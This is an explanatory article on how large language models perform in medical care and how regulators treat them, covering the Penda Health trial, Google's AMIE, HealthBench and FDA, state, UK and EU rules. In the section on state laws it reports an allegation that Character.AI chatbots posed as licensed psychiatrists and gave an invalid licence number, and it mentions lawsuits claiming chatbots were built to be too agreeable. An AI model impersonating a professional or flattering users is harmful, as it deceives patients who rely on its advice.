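The largest body of evidence on an LLM in everyday care comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that runs on an OpenAI model and checks the officer's notes during the visit. A green signal means the tool found no problem, yellow means it has advice, and red means it found a possibly serious mistake.

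Penda and OpenAI first studied the tool in about 40,000 visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025) reports that clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study measured errors, not whether patients recovered.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then studied patients' health in a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which an expert panel judged. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* gives death and unresolved symptoms as examples of treatment failure.

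Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the difference was not statistically significant.

The raw and adjusted figures lean in opposite directions, which may be because the two groups of patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw an officer with AI Consult, while at another only 90 of 675 did. If patients at some clinics were sicker, the raw comparison would partly measure differences between clinics. Adjusting for this is reasonable, but the adjusted result still ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

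Other results were clearer. Family doctors reviewed 2,000 of the visits and more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used AI Consult. They worked from written records, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The tool cost about four cents per patient, less than the 15 cents it appeared to save on antibiotics.

The panel also examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings. It rated 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. Professional review of an LLM's advice is a safeguard, but this result suggests that professionals don't always do it well.

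Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment failure is so rare in primary care. The trial used a 2025 version of GPT-4o, and the team describes its results as a benchmark for that time rather than a lasting estimate.

Little of this applies to a consumer chatbot. At Penda, a trained person examined the patient and typed the notes, and the patient never saw the tool. The system also had instructions to follow Kenyan treatment guidelines. The trial shows that an LLM can help a clinician without obvious danger, though it was too small to rule out rare harms. It did not test whether a patient alone can describe an illness well or act sensibly on the reply.

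Agweyu and colleagues also cite two randomised trials of chatbots in 2026. One chatbot was meant to help patients move from primary to specialist care, and researchers designed the other with a local community. Both were built for a particular setting, so they too are closer to Penda's tool than to ordinary ChatGPT.

### AMIE and long-term care

AMIE, Google's research system, has come closer to doing a doctor's job. Its clinic study tested a single conversation before an appointment, whereas *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Saab, Stutz and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2026) tested whether AMIE could plan a patient's care over several visits.

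This version of AMIE had two parts. One talked to the patient, and the other searched clinical guidelines, drafted four plans and combined them into one, with references to the guidelines it had used. Planning took about 80 seconds.

The peer review file for *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2026) describes a randomised, blinded comparison of the AI system AMIE with 21 primary care doctors on 100 invented cases. Professional actors played the patients, according to *From diagnosis to treatment* (Liévin and Palepu, 2025), an early account of the research. Specialists rated AMIE's plans as at least as good overall as the doctors'. MIRA, a second system described in the same week's *Nature*, also performed at least as well as physicians, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

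One of AMIE's sample plans had omissions that such a rating can hide. The fictional patient had an undiagnosed phaeochromocytoma, a tumour that can cause dangerous surges in blood pressure. AMIE ordered the right hormone tests and arranged a follow-up visit, but it did not mention genetic testing or explicitly consider whether the patient was already in a blood pressure crisis. The second omission resembles the missed emergencies in the triage tests.

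The study supports the claim that an LLM can write a good treatment plan when it has guidelines to search and a cooperative patient to question. It can't show whether the plans would make anyone better, because the patients were actors who didn't have a disease, forget tablets or develop side effects. The public can't use this version of AMIE. A person who asks Gemini about blood pressure gets a related model without the planning system that the study tested.

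### HealthBench and what its scores mean

Developers need a quicker test than a trial. In 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, which contains 5,000 conversations about health. For each conversation, doctors from a group of 262 working with OpenAI wrote criteria for what a reply should or should not contain. They gave each criterion points, with negative points for harmful content. Another LLM checks the model's reply against every criterion, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

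The woman with a potassium result of 5.4 can serve as an invented example:

| Criterion | Points | Reply meets it? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about palpitations, weakness and other warning signs | +8 | Yes |
| Recommends contacting the clinic about a repeat test | +7 | Yes |
| Explains that burst blood cells can raise the reading | +5 | No |
| Tells her to stop lisinopril without asking a doctor | −9 | Yes |

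The reply earns 8 + 7 − 9 = 6 points out of 20, or 30%. A reply that only recommended contacting the clinic would earn 7 points, or 35%. The two scores are almost the same, but only the first reply could lead her to stop a medicine. Averaging over thousands of conversations makes such differences even harder to see.

In the original results, GPT-4o scored 32% and o3, a later OpenAI model, scored 60%. Replies lose points for leaving out useful information as well as for errors, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that 40% of the answers were wrong. OpenAI also made a harder set of 1,000 conversations, on which GPT-5 scored 46% in August 2025. HealthBench Professional followed in 2026, and the GPT-5.6 models beat GPT-5.5 on it. Scores on OpenAI's tests have risen quickly, and the improvement is probably real, since doctors wrote the criteria and models from other companies have improved too.

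The tests still leave out much of what matters to patients:

- They grade the reply, not whether the reader understood or followed it.
- They have no outcome, such as a diagnosis a doctor later confirmed or a visit to hospital.
- An average says little about the worst answers. When OpenAI took the worst of 16 replies to each conversation, o3's score fell by about a third.
- OpenAI designed the tests and also trains models to do well on health questions.

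An LLM used as a marker can also be biased towards AI-written text. When Google's team had Gemini compare AMIE's draft plans with reference plans, it rated AMIE's higher in 75% to 95% of comparisons, and the researchers attributed some of this to that known bias. HealthBench's fixed criteria should limit this problem because the marker checks one point at a time instead of choosing between responses. OpenAI also found that its marker agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another.

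### How chatbots stay outside FDA review

In US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, curing or preventing disease. The FDA can judge this intention from the company's claims and from the product's design, so a disclaimer helps a company but doesn't settle the question. There are three main ways for health software to avoid review:

| Route | What it covers | Does it fit a consumer chatbot? |
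|---|---|---|
| General wellness | Low-risk products for a healthy lifestyle | Sleep and fitness coaching may fit, but explaining a disease does not |
| Decision support | Advice to health professionals who can check the reasons for it | No, if the user is a patient |
| No medical purpose | General tools whose makers do not offer them for medical use | Yes, and most chatbots rely on this |

The FDA revised its guidance on the first two on 6 January 2026, the day before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health. Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, presented the changes as a way to promote AI innovation, but neither document specifically mentions AI (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*).

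Under its *General Wellness* (2026) guidance, the FDA does not intend to check whether low-risk wellness products are medical devices, or to enforce the rules on premarket review and harm reporting if they are. The policy excludes any product that refers to specific diseases or diagnostic thresholds, recommends specific clinical action, or gives guidance on treatment. ChatGPT's health feature can explain a diagnosis and discuss drugs, so the whole product would be hard to describe as general wellness.

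The decision-support exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act has four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals from tests and sensors. It must work with medical information, support a health professional's decision, and explain its advice well enough for the professional to review it independently. Consumer chatbots advise patients rather than health professionals, so the exemption does not cover them, however clear their explanations are.

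The January revision also loosened the rules for tools that professionals use. The FDA now exempts some software from review even if it gives a single recommendation or a risk score. For example, a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and a blood test could be exempt, but it would need review if it predicted the risk over the next 24 hours, because a doctor would have less time to question the result.

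These rules can treat two products very differently when they give the same information. A wellness watch is allowed to tell users that seeing a professional could help if a blood pressure reading is outside its usual range, but it may not call the reading abnormal or name a disease. The wearer can type the same reading into a chatbot, which can call it high blood pressure and explain which drugs doctors use to treat it. Gonzalez and Newberger expect the watch's vague message to confuse people. The chatbot's answer may be more useful, but nobody has had to show that it is safe.

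The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that developers and consumers often can't tell whether the FDA's wellness policy covers an AI product. McCarty (2026) suggested in *OpenAI’s GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide* that ChatGPT Health could bring OpenAI under FDA rules if professionals used it. For now, commercial chatbots remain outside FDA oversight, according to MedTech Dive.

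### What the FDA is considering

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It suggests judging risk on two scales: how far the software goes, from giving information to acting on its own, and how much harm a wrong output could do. Explaining what potassium does would rate low on both, while writing a schedule for stopping an epilepsy drug would rate high on both, or close to it.

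Lenz (2026) reports in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA's paper has 26 questions for the public. One proposal would let companies such as OpenAI voluntarily file confidential information about a general model. The maker of a medical device built on that model could then use the information in its own application, but would still have to test the finished device. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the maker monitored it closely afterwards.

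The FDA's discussion paper doesn't settle which chatbots are medical devices. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), it acknowledges that "some or all" of the generative AI functions now used in healthcare may fall outside the agency's focus, but doesn't list them. The law firm thinks formal policy could take months or years. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page states that the paper changes no policy and does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work.

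UpDoc, an FDA-cleared product, already lets adults with diabetes talk to an LLM to adjust their insulin under a plan their doctor has set. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) dates the clearance to December 2025. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the LLM handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm that always gives the same answer to the same inputs calculates the dose. The FDA cleared UpDoc in the same category as drug dose calculators.

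A spokesperson for the US health department nevertheless told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device with generative AI. Both accounts could be right if the agency regards only the dose calculator as the device, and not the LLM that talks to patients. Either way, UpDoc's design lets researchers test the riskiest part by checking every dose the algorithm might recommend, though the LLM could still transcribe a blood sugar reading incorrectly or explain the dose badly.

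### State laws, licences and lawsuits

US states license doctors, and several have started to apply related rules to AI. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars AI products from using titles, phrases or design features that falsely suggest a licensed health professional is giving the advice. Professional licensing boards can act against companies that break it. Steptoe reports that Illinois banned AI-provided therapy in August 2025 and Rhode Island did the same in June 2026.

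AB 489 deals with impersonation, so a chatbot that calls itself a doctor may break the law even if its answer is right. Bad advice is a separate matter, and a chatbot that openly describes itself as an AI may comply with this law even if it gives a dangerous schedule for stopping a drug.

A broader theory is that a chatbot practises medicine without a licence when it diagnoses someone or recommends treatment. Pennsylvania used this argument against Character.AI in May 2026, alleging that the company's chatbots posed as licensed psychiatrists and that one gave an invalid licence number. The argument is harder to make against a general chatbot. States wrote their licensing laws for people, so a court would have to decide whether software can practise medicine, or whether the company does so through it. It would also have to separate personal medical advice from the general information that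 books and websites have long given. Some lawsuits against OpenAI allege unlicensed practice, but no court appears to have accepted the claim yet.

Most of the cases rely on product liability, the law on injuries from defective products. A family might argue that the company designed the chatbot to be too agreeable or failed to warn users, and that this caused the harm. Such claims don't depend on whether the FDA regards the chatbot as a medical device. Families can use them to get compensation and force companies to disclose documents, but only after somebody has been hurt. Proving that the chatbot caused the harm can also be difficult, as the individual cases showed.

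### The United Kingdom and the European Union

In British law, whether a chatbot counts as a medical device also depends on the purpose its developer declares. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has said since 2023 that a general-purpose LLM is unlikely to be a medical device, but probably is one if its developer claims it can be used for a medical purpose. In September 2025 the agency set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

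The European Union uses a similar test but has stricter rules for products that meet it. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally needs approval from an independent body, even if its risk is moderate. The EU's AI Act sets further duties for such devices, but these do not apply yet. Providers of ordinary chatbots have lighter duties under the Act, such as making clear that the user is talking to a machine.

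The EU is also changing its compensation law. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt rules that treat software as a product, so an injured person could claim for a defect without proving that the company was careless. In some cases where the technology makes proof too difficult, courts will be able to presume a defect or its link to the harm. The rules cover only products that go on the market after that date, and it is not yet clear how courts will apply them to a chatbot that changes every few months.

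### Lighter rules or device-style review?

Supporters of lighter rules worry about losing the benefits. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents technology companies as well as health systems, so its members have money at stake. But people with no doctor to call would also lose out if strict rules led companies to stop their chatbots from discussing health. Some would turn to a web search, and others to a less careful chatbot.

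Requiring trials may also be impractical. If a trial in primary care needs 139,000 patients to detect a benefit, few companies could complete one before the model was out of date. Regulatory review doesn't guarantee useful evidence, since very few clearance documents for AI devices include a randomised trial.

Supporters of stricter rules point out that a small company needed a trial of 900 people to sell one eye test, while a chatbot can advise millions of people about any disease without a trial. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she considers commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic illnesses, wants more oversight whether or not companies market their chatbots for health.

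Doctors have their own interest in the outcome. Provider groups want developers to be responsible for the safety of generative AI devices, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them, according to Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. This would also reduce the risk that a doctor pays for a developer's mistake. The AMA, the largest association of American doctors, supports oversight that depends on risk. The FDA received hundreds of comments in all, Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

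Requiring companies to report harm seems easier to justify than requiring approval of every chatbot in advance. Reporting would not delay a useful product, and it would begin to supply the figures that both sides' claims lack. Disclaimers, by contrast, let a company benefit from disowning a use it knows is common.

Regulators could also apply stricter rules to particular functions, such as advising on urgency or changing a dose, but not to explanations of medical terms. Each function is narrow enough to test on a fixed set of cases whenever the company changes the model. But a single message can turn a conversation about how lamotrigine works into a request for a schedule to stop taking it. Microsoft's study of Copilot showed that software can already sort health conversations by topic, but a safety rule would require it to recognise that change during the conversation.
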